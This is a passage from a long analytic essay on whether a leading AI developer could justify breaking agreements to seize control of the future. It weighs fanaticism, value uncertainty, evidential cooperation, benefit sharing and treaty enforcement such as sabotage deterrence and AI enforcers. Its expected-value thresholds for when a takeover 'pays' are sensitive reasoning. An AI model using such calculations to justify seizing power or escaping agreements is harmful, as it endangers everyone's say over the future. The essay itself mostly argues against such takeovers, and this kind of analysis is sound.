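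The main objection is that people who acted alone have often done a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues accept this and cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. The post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged that a warning of American missiles was false. It argues that fear, loyalty and punishment already discourage people from acting alone, so a further rule against it would mostly slow progress.

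This is a good argument against a general rule of conformity, but a weak defence of a takeover. Ellsberg exposed a government, and Tubman and Schindler helped people escape those who had power over them. None of the three took permanent control of anybody. If Ellsberg had been wrong, later governments could have dealt with the consequences, but nobody could correct a mistaken singleton.

The calculation also assumes that the actors share an idea of the common good and disagree only about the facts. If the five have different values, one of them may correctly conclude that a takeover would serve its own values. The others would then have to deter it, because it would not be making a factual mistake that a vote could correct.

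### Whether enormous stakes should dominate

Even if A's judgement is sound and no right or promise rules out acting on it, it might still be wrong to let a tiny chance of an enormous good outweigh everything else. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) gives the example of someone choosing between two charities for a $2,000 donation. One would use the money to prevent a death from malaria. The other does speculative research that has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. The research has the higher expected value, even if its chance of success is one in 10^100.

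*Fanaticism*, as Wilkinson defines it, is the view that for any guaranteed good and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough to make gambling on it better than taking the guarantee. Most people find this absurd, but it is hard to avoid. Someone who can guarantee a million happy lives could give that up for a 99% chance of ten million, then keep making the same kind of exchange, each time multiplying the prize by ten and the probability by 0.99. Every exchange looks sensible, but after 1,000 of them the chance of getting anything is about one in 23,000, and after 2,000 it is about one in 540 million.

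Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of how to weigh tiny chances of enormous gains has an unpleasant feature. A *reckless* theory recommends giving up any guaranteed good for a tiny chance of something enormous. A *timid* theory allows people to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. The only way to avoid both is to deny that C is better than A whenever C is better than B and B is better than A.

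One kind of timid theory caps value, like the bounded functions in the earlier examples. Under such a theory, an extra happy life adds less when the world already contains a lot of value, so how much A should risk today could depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson finds such results harder to believe than fanaticism. Russell (2021) examines two arguments of this kind in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, and Wilkinson replies to his objections in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. According to a summary of Christian Tarsney's "Against Anti-Fanaticism", sceptics could take a middle position by adopting incomplete preferences, which neither require fanatical choices nor rule them out.

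The dispute over fanaticism matters most when a developer would break its word for a tiny improvement in the odds. In the example with C, breaking the agreement raised the expected value from 0.28 to 0.48 and the probabilities were ordinary, so someone who rejects fanaticism could still accept breaking it.

The case for taking everything would still be weaker if there were a limit to how good a future could be. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical society of a hundred billion people, all free and wonderfully happy. Intuitively, a 0.1% chance of any better future would not be worth a 99.9% risk of extinction. If A's partners would create a society like that, A would gain little by cheating them.

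The paper finds it much less plausible that badness has a limit than that goodness does. A world of people in agony seems to get many times worse if it becomes ten times larger, no matter how large it already was. If goodness has a limit and badness doesn't, an altruist has little reason to take over from a decent rival but could have an overwhelming reason to stop a cruel one.

### Double or nothing

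Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, defended something close to the reckless position in a 2022 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen described a game with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried said he would play it, and keep playing double or nothing, provided the separate Earths did not affect each other.

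Each round has a 51% chance of doubling the number of Earths and otherwise destroys them all, so it multiplies the expected number by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. Ten rounds raise the expected number from 1 to about 1.22, but the player has only about a 0.12% chance (0.51^10) of ending up with 1,024 Earths, and otherwise has none. Someone who values Earths linearly and accepts the first round has the same reason to accept every later one, and will therefore play until everything is gone. Someone who values them logarithmically would refuse the first round.

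To take over the accessible universe, a developer might also have to hide its work, overtake its rivals, keep control of its AI, survive any attack and then hold on to power. If each step had an 80% chance of success, the chance of completing all five would be only about 33%. Those odds might deter a leader who calculated them in advance, but a leader who considered one step at a time could accept an 80% chance each time and keep going.

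FTX collapsed later in 2022, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud the following year. His answer to the thought experiment shows that at least one very rich person was prepared to defend such gambles with everyone's future. It would be a mistake to blame the fraud on that answer, since people also commit fraud without reasoning about expected value.

### When the actor may be wrong about values

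So far A has been sure what a good future would contain. Suppose instead that an actor is 30% confident in its own values and thinks that one of four other value systems is correct otherwise. An agreement would give each of the five a fifth of the accessible universe. The actor could try to seize everything for its own values, with a probability q of success. To compare the two options, assume that:

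- exactly one of the five value systems is correct;
- value is linear in the resources that go to the correct system, and resources used for the others are worth nothing;
- the same amount is at stake whichever system is correct;
- a failed attempt leaves nothing for anyone, and the chance of failure does not depend on which system is correct;
- breaking the agreement is not bad in itself.

Under the agreement, the correct system gets a fifth of the resources, whichever it is, so the agreement is worth 0.2. Seizing everything is worth 1 if the attempt succeeds and the actor's values are correct, which has a probability of 0.3q. The actor should therefore try only if

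0.3q > 0.2, or q > 2/3.

Seizing everything is better than keeping the deal only if the attempt would succeed more than two times in three. For an actor that was certain of its values, the attempt would need to succeed only one time in five. The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Change to the assumptions | Seizing everything is better if its chance of success is above |
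| --- | --- |
| None | 67% |
| The actor is 50% confident in its values | 40% |
| The actor is 20% confident in its values | never |
| Value grows with the square root of resources | never |
| Resources used for the other systems are worth half as much, not nothing | 92% |
| The actor's own values, if correct, have ten times as much at stake | 25% |
| A winner with the wrong values has an even chance of adopting the right ones | 31% |
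| After a failed attempt, the other four systems share everything equally | 20% |

An actor planning a takeover would probably appeal to one of the last two rows. It could promise to reflect carefully after winning, but *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that a dictator might find out what is right and not care, or avoid finding out so as not to change his mind. The last row describes a failure that harms only the actor, which is possible if its rivals stop it in time, but not if the attempt leads to nuclear war or loss of control.

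It is also unclear how to compare the stakes under different value systems. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible will put a far higher value on the accessible universe than someone who cares about art or honour will. If the actor accepts these valuations as they stand, the view that assigns the highest value will dominate its decisions even when the actor has little confidence in that view, much as a tiny chance of an enormous prize dominates a fanatic's decisions. The same paper describes several ways to put moral theories on a common scale, and notes that philosophers disagree about which is correct and whether such comparisons mean anything.

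The example also leaves out the fairness of sharing and the gains from trade among the five groups, both of which would make the agreement look better.

### Choosing on behalf of similar actors

Decision theory may provide another reason to keep an agreement. In a single round of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each developer gains by cheating. The payoffs are still 5 for cheating a partner who complies, 3 each if both comply and 1 each if both cheat. A developer who complies while the other cheats gets 0.

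Now suppose that the two developers choose at the same time but think alike, so that each has a probability c of making the same choice as the other. A developer that complies can expect 3c, while one that cheats can expect c + 5(1 − c). Complying looks better if

3c > 5 − 4c, or c > 5/7,

which is about 71%. *Evidential cooperation* is cooperating for this reason: one's own choice is evidence of what similar agents choose. Two developers that took advice from copies of the same AI system might be similar enough.

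If the universe is very large, there may be a huge number of civilisations beyond anyone's reach, many with a leading actor that has to decide whether to break its agreements. Suppose that five value systems are equally common among these leaders. If all the leaders keep their agreements, each system gets a fifth of the resources in every civilisation, or 20% of the total. Suppose instead that they all defect, each succeeds with probability q, and failure leaves nothing for anyone. Each system then gets everything in a fraction q of the civilisations it leads, or 20% × q of the total. With a 70% chance of success, this is 14%. So even a leader that is certain of its values and considers twice the resources twice as good should want all the leaders to cooperate, unless defection always succeeds. If it considered only its own civilisation, it would defect whenever q was above 20%.

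A person could reasonably reject several of the argument's premises. According to causal decision theory, an act should be judged by what it brings about. A leader on Earth can't influence leaders in distant galaxies, so on this view their choices give it no reason to cooperate. The argument also assumes that the leader cares what happens in places it can never see or affect, and that its choice is evidence about what leaders with different values will do. If only leaders who share its values think as it does, defecting would be good news for it, because it would suggest that those leaders were defecting while everyone else cooperated.

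Very little is known about how other civilisations reason, or whether any exist. Evidential cooperation is more convincing between two similar companies that can at least study each other on Earth than between a company and civilisations outside the observable universe.

### The cosmic host

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) considers whether powers greater than any winner on Earth might already exist. Bostrom defines a *cosmic host* as an entity or group of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. It might be a group of very advanced civilisations, the operators of a simulation in which we live, or a god. He thinks a host probably exists, because there are so many ways one could.

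If the members of the host have norms, we might have selfish reasons to respect them, since the host could treat us or our AI according to how we behaved. There could also be moral reasons. Bostrom compares us to a passenger in a shared sleeping compartment. If the others all want the window open, even a passenger strong enough to close it may have a reason to leave it open. He warns that a "hard maximizing mindset" might itself be wrong, and recommends building superintelligence that will be a "good cosmic citizen". It would be hard to call a developer a good citizen if it broke its promises in order to seize every galaxy.

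Nobody knows what the norms are, though, or whether they have anything to do with agreements between human companies. Bostrom allows that more powerful civilisations might have more say in setting them. He also suspects that the host would dislike delays that made humanity much less likely ever to build superintelligence, so it might object to some agreements to stop development. He worries less about a leading developer voluntarily pausing for six months to check its safety measures than about a worldwide moratorium, which could easily become permanent.

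An actor could also give the host too much weight. If it kept its promises only because of a tiny chance of an enormous cosmic reward, it would be relying on the same reasoning that makes fanaticism look absurd, and it could just as easily imagine a host that rewards ambition.

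## The moral case for sharing the benefits

A developer could win the race without breaking any promise and still keep everything for itself. That would violate Bostrom's common good principle, under which superintelligence must benefit all humanity. The principle doesn't specify how much each person should get, or whether a generous winner may keep all the power. Bostrom and colleagues give several reasons for sharing, which support sharing quite different amounts.

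### Paying people for the risk

Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If a developer builds a superintelligence that might destroy humanity, she bears the risk without having agreed to it, so fairness requires that she also get some of the benefit if things go well. They generalise this into a *Risk Compensation Principle*, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the risks that others impose on them, especially where nobody could pay for the harm afterwards. Extinction is the extreme case, since nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

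Suppose a project has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and a life is valued at $1 million. Each person then has an expected loss of $50,000. For eight billion people this comes to $400 trillion, about as much as all the world's capital, so no developer could pay it in advance. If the developer pays only if it succeeds, and its chance of success is 95%, it owes each person about $52,600. A developer that doubled the risk to 10% by breaking a safety agreement would owe each person about $111,000.

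A winner with the resources of a few stars could pay these sums and keep nearly everything else, so the argument supports a fixed payment rather than an equal share. It also doesn't show that the developer may impose the risk, since many people would refuse a 5% chance of death at any price. A developer could argue, however, that a cure for ageing would already compensate most people. Bostrom and colleagues accept part of this, warning that people may give up useful experiments if they have to pay for the risks they create but get no credit for the benefits.

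### Insurance before anyone knows the winner

Nobody knows who will build superintelligence first. People who value each additional resource less as they have more would therefore gain by agreeing now to share the benefits, much as homeowners gain by insuring against fire. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar idea as a test of justice, in which people choose the rules of their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing what place they will have in it.

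People's uncertainty about their own prospects fades over time. The head of a leading laboratory already knows that he has better odds than a villager in Azerbaijan, so he has less reason to want an agreement to share the benefits as insurance. The moral test still applies to him, because it depends on which rule he would accept if he might turn out to be the villager.

Suppose one of 100 people will win a prize and the other 99 will have one unit each. If they all value resources logarithmically, an equal split is best for each of them before they know who will win, but the winner can provide much of its benefit by giving away a small part of the prize.

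| Winner shares out among the others | Benefit, as a share of what an equal split provides, if the prize is 10,000 units | The same, if the prize is a trillion units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 15% | 80% |
| 10% | 53% | 90% |

The insurance argument favours equality, but the larger the prize, the less people lose by settling for a small guaranteed share. If people valued resources linearly, they would not care how the winner divided the prize, because their average share would be the same.

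Bostrom and colleagues extend the argument to power and conclude that people should keep a decent degree of control over their own lives, for instance through inalienable rights. Money can't fully replace such control, because a large income is poor insurance if a ruler can cancel it at any time.

### When a thousandth is enough

An actor with vast resources could greatly benefit everyone by giving away a tiny share of them. If a thousandth of the starlight within reach were divided equally among the eight billion people now alive, each would get the output of more than ten million Suns. Bostrom and colleagues note that it hardly matters whether a poor state gives 0.1% of its income or nothing, but 0.1% of an extremely rich state's income could be enough to give everyone in the world an excellent life.

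They make the same point about farm animals. A government that cares only slightly about animals may allow factory farming while meat is expensive, but it will discourage the practice once its country is rich enough, which a government that did not care at all would never do. In a very rich future, it therefore matters most that the people in charge care at least a little. Bostrom and his co-authors call this *epsilon-magnanimity*, after the mathematical symbol for a tiny positive quantity. A winner certain to give away 0.1% would be better than one with an even chance of giving away 40% or nothing, although the second would give away far more on average.

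A generous minimum works only for wants that limited resources can satisfy, and that others would accept if not for the resources they use. It would not satisfy someone who wanted as many happy lives as possible, or someone who could not bear to rank second. It also would not settle a conflict between two religions that each wanted to abolish the other.

Either a single generous actor or many actors with different values could provide the minimum. A developer that cheated its partners, took control of the world and then ended poverty would meet this standard, and it could also compensate everyone for the risk. These two arguments imply that a winner should share the benefits, but not that it was wrong to win by cheating.

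### Goods that many people want for moral reasons

Dividing power gives each person a share to spend, and it also affects *moral public goods*. These are things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, even if they will never use them themselves, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) examines these goods.

Suppose a million people each own a galaxy, which they can fill with either simulations of themselves or happy civilisations. Each person values his own simulations a thousand times as much as happy civilisations, and other people's simulations not at all. If everyone simulates himself, each gets one galaxy of what he wants most, which we can count as 1. If they all create happy civilisations instead, each gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much, which comes to 1,000. In general, if N people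 value the shared good at a fraction m of the private one, they all gain by funding it together whenever Nm is greater than 1.

This is a kind of moral trade that can bring much larger gains than the usual kind. In a usual moral trade, two people might have a galaxy each, with one caring about pleasure and the other about freedom. If they find a way of life that is almost ideal by both standards, each gets nearly full value from two galaxies instead of one, so the trade at most doubles what they have. To gain a hundredfold this way, 100 people would need a compromise that was almost ideal by 100 different standards.

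But each of the million owners has a reason to cheat. Someone who simulates himself while the other 999,999 pay gets 999.999 + 1, or about 1,001, which is slightly more than the 1,000 he gets by paying. This is a prisoner's dilemma with a million players. A contract that takes effect only if enough people sign may not solve this, because people may hope it goes through without them. Forethought considers a contract among 100 million people that needs 90% to sign. Each would pay $1 and get a benefit worth $900, but if each values the shared good only 0.001% as much as the private one, the contract has about a 0.001% chance of taking effect. Forethought therefore thinks a government with the power to tax is the best solution so far.

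In a larger example, ten billion people have $100 trillion between them. Let x be what a person spends on basic goods such as food and housing, y what he spends on simulations of himself, and g what everyone together spends on the shared good. Each person's utility is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10^-12)g.

An extra dollar of basic goods adds 1/(2√x) to a person's utility, where x is what he already spends on them. Once x reaches $400, this falls to 0.025, which is what a dollar of simulations adds. A sole ruler therefore spends $400 on basic goods and the rest on simulations. He buys none of the shared good, because a dollar of simulations adds five billion times as much to his utility. When all ten billion people contribute together, each dollar a person gives brings $10 billion for the shared good, which adds 0.05 to his utility. This is twice what a dollar of simulations adds, so people stop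 buying simulations. They also spend only $100 each on basic goods, because beyond that an extra dollar adds less than 0.05.

| Who controls the money | Basic goods | Simulations | Shared good | Utility of each person in control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One ruler | $400 | almost $100 trillion | nothing | 2.5 trillion |
| Ten billion people, each acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | nothing | 260 |
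| Ten billion people, acting together | $1 trillion | nothing | $99 trillion | 505 |

The ruler has no selfish reason to share power, since he would fall from 2.5 trillion to 505. But behind a veil of ignorance, a one in ten billion chance of being the ruler is worth only 250 on average, about half of what sharing provides. So people who value simulations linearly would still choose to divide power, even though they would otherwise have no reason to insure one another, because together they could fund something they all want.

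The result depends on how people value private and shared goods. It fails if they spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on moral causes however much good the money does, as people today seem to. In that case, neither dividing power nor working together makes a difference. A sole ruler can do slightly better than a group if private wants can be fully satisfied. Suppose there are a million units of resources, one unit satisfies each person's private wants, and people value the shared good so little that they satisfy those wants first. A sole ruler would then have 999,999 units left for the shared good, while a thousand people would have 999,000.

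Diminishing returns can make divided power either the best arrangement or the worst. Suppose u = √x + 0.1√g, where x is now all private spending. By Forethought's formulas, a sole ruler spends about 1% of everything on the shared good. A thousand people spend 91% if they act together, but 0.001% if they act separately, because each has less to spend and hopes the others will pay.

People may also agree on something worthless or bad. Forethought's examples include punishing wrongdoers too harshly and leaving vast regions of space as nature reserves. Small groups may prefer to cooperate among themselves. A nationalist who values his country's good a hundred times as much as everyone's would do ten times better in a deal with a billion compatriots than in one with ten billion people worldwide. A tax also has to be enforced, and Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* notes that public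 goods would be hard to fund among independent settlements in space, where no government could force anyone to contribute.

### One benevolent ruler

The sole ruler in Forethought's example spends nothing on others unless he believes in evidential cooperation with other civilisations. A real ruler might be kinder. In 2026 some people worried about AI argued that one person with completely secure power would probably treat everyone well, and that this might be safer than giving many people equally powerful AI.

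On this view, past tyrants are a poor guide to how a ruler with a loyal superintelligence would behave. They needed other people's labour, feared a violent death if they lost power, and relied on officials who lied to them. A Soviet regional party chief, for example, promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that output collapsed in later years. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would need nobody's labour, fear nobody and have an honest adviser. Most people wish others more good than ill, and this ruler could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. He would also have centuries to listen to critics and reconsider. One supporter of this view guesses that there is still a 1% to 10% chance of a truly horrible outcome.

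The comparison with divided power relies on a fear of new weapons. If a thousand people each had AI that could build a weapon able to kill everyone, and each had an independent 0.1% chance of using it, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63%. Preventing this might take surveillance so thorough that whoever ran it would rule the world anyway. Opponents reply that everyone else's AI would improve too, so they could cure an engineered virus or shoot down an assassin's drone. That may be true of viruses and drones, but the defenders would have to succeed against every weapon anyone ever invented.

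Critics compare absolute power to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which wise characters refuse because they fear what it would do to them. These critics think people behave decently largely because they depend on others with similar power. A ruler who depends on nobody has less reason to behave decently. He can also choose an AI adviser that flatters him, and he faces no hardship that would make him question himself. He might create new beings he likes better than people.

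Both sides can use King Leopold II of Belgium as an example. He was a tolerable king to the Belgians while his agents in the Congo committed atrocities to obtain rubber. Critics point out that he behaved far worse where nobody could hold him to account. Supporters answer that he wanted the rubber, whereas a ruler with a galaxy would want nothing from his subjects. But European settlers in North America did not need the native peoples' labour either, and still drove them off land the settlers wanted. A ruler who valued each additional unit of resources as much as the last could similarly want the space his subjects occupied.

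Reasoning from what most people are like also ignores which people are likely to seize control. Even if secure power would improve most people, a ruler who won by betraying his partners is less likely to be kind than someone chosen at random. Suppose that 2% of leaders are cruel, and that cruel leaders are ten times as likely as others to break an agreement and seize control. About 17% of those who seize control will then be cruel.

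Some critics also object to kind rulers. A slave with a kind master is still a slave, because the master could change his mind at any time. Similarly, however much a benevolent dictator gave his subjects, they would have no protection if he turned against them.

Several equally powerful rulers might be worse for ordinary people than one if they competed. They could spend most of their resources on defeating each other, and those who spent the least on their subjects would have an advantage. This is an argument against rivalry more than against shared power, since people who jointly controlled one AI would have no rival to fight and could restrain a cruel member. Even the supporter of one-person rule thinks a small cooperative group would probably be safer, and would prefer to delay superintelligence or build AI that follows shared values instead of anyone's orders.

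### Rich, but permanently unequal

Even people who want to share the benefits disagree about how much inequality between shares is acceptable. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes in detail what its authors think should happen, rather than what they expect. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that the delay is meant to spread power widely and keep the transition reversible. In the scenario, the economy still roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s.

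The dispute is mainly about the epilogue and a supplement on space. In the epilogue, people receive claims on resources in space and may sell them. The rich use assets on Earth to buy other people's galaxies, so wealth from before AGI largely determines who owns the universe. There is a permanent underclass, though its members are rich by 2026 standards.

Such inequality could last because nobody could work their way up. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an earlier essay's argument that AI would do all the work, including founding companies, and would give everyone equally good investment advice. All fortunes would then grow at the same rate, so someone who started with a thousand times as much as his neighbour would always have a thousand times as much.

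One reason to accept this is that people prefer some continuity. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish *concentration*, in which wealth and power become more unequal, from *permutation*, in which they pass to different people. They suggest limiting both, partly so that people can rely on their agreements through the transition. Keeping present fortunes prevents permutation, but letting people sell galaxies freely allows concentration. Supporters can also compare the plan with the likely alternatives, and even a critic of the epilogue wrote that he would be grateful for such a future. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) sets a higher standard and asks what it would take for the transition to rank among America's finest hours.

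The critic argues that the inequality would be in length of life, not just in luxuries, because people with more energy could live longer. Somebody with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as somebody with one. The argument holds if extra years never lose their value. But a single star could power one person's life for far longer than the universe has existed, so it is hard to see the owner of a whole galaxy as too poor to live a long life. The inequality is more troubling for people who want to create other happy lives, since each extra galaxy would support as many more lives as the last.

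A better objection is that property gives people power. The very rich could use their wealth to change the laws and take what others have, so a guaranteed minimum might not last. To prevent this, power must be equal enough for ordinary people to defend their share, even if they have no use for more resources. Wide ownership also helps to fund shared goods. In Forethought's larger example, the shared good is funded only if at least five billion people pay for it together. If sales left only four billion people owning galaxies, those owners would go back to simulating themselves.

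The critic therefore proposes banning people from selling their shares or using them as collateral. Pension rights often carry similar restrictions. When Russia privatised state companies in the 1990s, ordinary people received vouchers that they were free to sell. They mostly sold them cheaply, and control soon passed to a few owners. But a ban would also prevent good trades. For example, a person content with a few stars couldn't sell the rest of his galaxy to an altruist who would fill it with happy lives, even though both would be better off. Banning only the sale of political rights would protect people's power while allowing such trades, provided that owners of many galaxies couldn't buy political influence in other ways.

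The whole dispute assumes that property rights will survive superintelligence. *On Owning Galaxies* criticizes this assumption as unimaginative, along with the expectation that people will exchange OpenAI shares for galaxies. A reply to the essay accepts that misaligned AI would leave nobody with anything, and that AI aligned with the moral good might redistribute all wealth. But it argues that AI may instead follow its developer's specification, as it does now, and that existing property might then survive. This possibility seems a good enough reason to plan for property rights surviving, but not to count on it.

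Private ownership of galaxies could also protect cruelty, since an owner might fill theirs with suffering. Suppose 1% of people would do this. If everyone gets an equal share, about 1% of the galaxies will contain suffering. If one person chosen at random gets everything, there is a 1% chance that all the galaxies will. The expected share of galaxies with suffering is the same, but with divided ownership the other 99% of people can agree on a ban. The space supplement to *AI 2040* includes limits on torture and slavery, but says it might take advanced AI to work out exactly what they should cover. Somebody would also have to inspect the galaxies to enforce the limits, so the owners could not be fully independent.

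Another proposal is to leave most of space unallocated for now. The supplement mentions handing out 10% at once, 10% after a century and 10% after a millennium. The critic would allocate everything within 1,000 light years first, and leave more distant regions to later competitions or civic decisions. Cosmic expansion is slow enough that very little would be lost by waiting, and waiting would give people time to correct early mistakes, such as a rule that let anyone claim extra shares by copying himself. Bostrom and colleagues describe the same problem with votes. If digital people can vote and copy themselves freely, political power will go to whoever can afford the most copies.

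Leaving the division open might also make the years before superintelligence safer. If people believe that AGI will fix everyone's share forever, they have a reason to grab as much as they can beforehand and to oppose any safety measure that delays them. The supplement also notes this danger. A promise that even the losers will be rich makes losing less frightening, but an actor that values resources linearly will still race for the rest. Later rounds of allocation would give such an actor less to gain by being first, but only if it expected the winner to be unable to cancel them.

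## How an agreement to share could be enforced

Enforcement only has to make cheating unattractive, and how hard that is depends on what the cheat wants. By the earlier thresholds for the equal split, an actor with logarithmic value would need a 92.5% chance of success to find cheating worthwhile, while one with linear value would need about 50%. Suppose each of three independent safeguards has a 40% chance of stopping a cheat. One safeguard alone leaves a 60% chance of success, which deters the logarithmic actor but not the linear one. All three together leave about 22%, which deters both. But if a single breakthrough in AI could defeat all three at once, they would be little better than one.

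### Growing in step

No court can enforce an agreement between two great powers. Forethought suggests that they could agree to grow in proportion to each other, inspect each other and retaliate against small violations, so that neither ever gets far enough ahead to take everything. This works only if each can see what the other has, no single violation is decisive, and both care enough about the future.

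The faster the parties grow, the more often they need to inspect each other. Suppose two parties agree to double their computing power every year, but one secretly doubles its own every nine months. After t years the cheat has 2^(t/3) times as much computing power as its partner, so it takes three years to get twice as much and ten years to get ten times as much. Yearly inspections would probably catch it in time. But if, during an intelligence explosion, the honest party doubles its capability every two months and the cheat does so every month, the cheat is twice as capable after two months and ten times as capable after less than seven.

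The SALT and START treaties on nuclear arsenals relied on satellites and on-site inspections, which worked partly because missiles are large and take years to build. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences so that each side remained vulnerable to the other. Two AI powers could similarly agree that each keeps a way to disable the other's systems, so that a cheat would need a much larger lead before breaking the agreement. However, the United States lawfully withdrew from the 1972 treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice, and in an intelligence explosion six months might be long enough for one side to win.

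The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it. The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention, signed it in 1972, and then expanded a secret weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia admitted to it in 1992.

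Large data centres are easier to find than laboratories because they need a lot of electricity and thousands of specialised chips. But inspectors who count chips could miss a better algorithm, which fits on a memory stick and might add as much capability as a second data centre. The Soviet case mainly shows that a state can hide a very large violation for many years. It provides little evidence about decisive defection, because germ weapons never gave Moscow a way to overpower the United States.

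### Threatening to sabotage a leader

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the leading powers can already deter each other from seeking dominance through AI, a situation they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tries to pull ahead, its rivals can spy on the project, corrupt its training runs, attack the power supply of its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to try to pull ahead. They wanted governments to make clear how they would respond to particular acts, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

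For this to work, the follower has to recognise a bid for dominance while it can still stop it. Unlike a missile launch, an AI project might pass the point of no return without any visible change. The follower may therefore wait too long for proof, or attack at the first sign of progress and start a war over ordinary research. The leader can also make an attack harder by spreading its computing over many sites, putting it underground or improving its cyber defences. A leader close to success would have AI to help with all of this.

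Sabotage mostly just delays the leader, who can rebuild, and it doesn't by itself result in any sharing. It helps an agreement mainly by keeping both sides strong enough to bargain. Forethought warns that even this balance could be fragile, since a state might be able to amass the decisive technology in secret.

### Agreeing for twenty years at a time

A deal could also cover only the resources likely to be useful in the next 20 years, with a promise to negotiate again before it expires. Neither side would then have to decide how to share distant galaxies while it barely understood what they were worth.

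The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is the most encouraging precedent. Twelve countries signed it, including seven that claimed territory there. The treaty froze those claims, banned military activity and let the signatories inspect one another's stations. They also provided for a review after 30 years, partly because they did not know how valuable the continent's resources would turn out to be, and Forethought thinks this arguably made the treaty possible. After 30 years, no member asked for a review conference, and the members agreed to ban mining instead. But none of them had much to gain by cheating, because minerals under the ice would have been very expensive to extract and no Antarctic base could have given its owner power over the other members.

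If power has shifted by the time of the second negotiation, the terms will shift too. Suppose two countries that value resources logarithmically divide the first 20 years of resources when each has an even chance of winning a contest, and one later has a 90% chance of winning everything else. The follower would then accept as little as 2.5 of the remaining 10,000 units to avoid a contest. Both countries can foresee this, so each may spend the 20 years racing for the stronger position, which could cause the first agreement to fail.

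### Machines that keep the treaty

Each side could instead hand some decisions to AI systems that neither government could overrule. Forethought describes systems that would retaliate against a violation even after retaliation had stopped making sense. They would resemble the Soviet "Dead Hand" system for nuclear war, but could match the response to the offence. A government could even install systems designed to damage its own country if it broke the deal. This would make its promise credible, because breaking it would always leave the country worse off than keeping it.

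The other side has to know what these systems will do. A government could show inspectors one program and run another, or keep a hidden way to switch the system off. Even without deception, a system could make a mistake. If it had a one in 1,000 chance each year of retaliating against a violation that never happened, it would have about a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 years, and a journey to another galaxy would take much longer than that.

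The United States and China could avoid some of this by jointly building an impartial military, run by AI systems, with enough force to stop either of them from breaking the deal. People have never managed to build such a world police force, because whoever captured it would win everything. Forethought hopes an AI enforcer would be harder to capture, because both sides would design its motives and could check them.

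Building an AI enforcer would require a solution to the alignment problem good enough for two enemies to trust it with their survival. An enforcer that nobody could resist would also be a singleton, so a country that secretly designed it to favor its own side would win the contest without a fight. The country with the better AI would be in the best position to do this. Construction would also be dangerous, because the leading country could stop building the enforcer at any point before it became stronger than either country.

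The distances in space make enforcement harder. In *A nightwatchman on every probe*, Forethought points out that if an aggressor conquered an inhabited galaxy, nearby galaxies might take millions of years to find out, so a central force that punished people afterwards would be almost useless. An enforcer would have to travel with each expedition and prevent violations on the spot, and both sides would have to trust it before the first launch.

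### Building the AI together

Goldstein and Salib have proposed that rivals develop frontier AI in one shared project. This could remove much of the reason to race, since neither side would have to guess how far the other had got. Forethought compares this to European countries merging their trade policies and, later, many of their currencies, partly to make war between them less thinkable. But that took decades, and the countries started with fairly similar strengths.

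The agreement between Britain and the United States to share atomic research failed soon after the Second World War. Britain joined its research to the American effort under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, and in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration would continue after the war unless both countries decided to end it. Roosevelt died the following April. In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which stopped the sharing of nuclear secrets with any foreign country. Most members of Congress had never heard of the agreements with Britain, which were secret. Britain had to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952, and did not regain close cooperation until 1958.

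The United States did this to a close ally it did not want to conquer. Congress was worried about spies and wanted to protect a monopoly, and it could act easily because the factories were on American soil. A joint AI project in one country's data centres would have the same weakness. The partners could reduce it by dividing the equipment so that neither could run the system alone, but whichever learned more from the project could try to build a second system at home. The episode also shows that a leader's private promise may mean little to his successors.

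### A promise to give away extreme profits

Courts can enforce a company's promises, at least while the company is weaker than the state. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies bind themselves, before any of them is close to extreme profits, to donate a large part of those profits for the benefit of humanity. The donation would be calculated like an income tax, with brackets set as shares of world output. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profits above 10%.

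| Company's yearly profit, as a share of world output | Donation, as a share of world output | Donation, as a share of the profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.009% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 18% |
| 50% | 21.8% | 44% |

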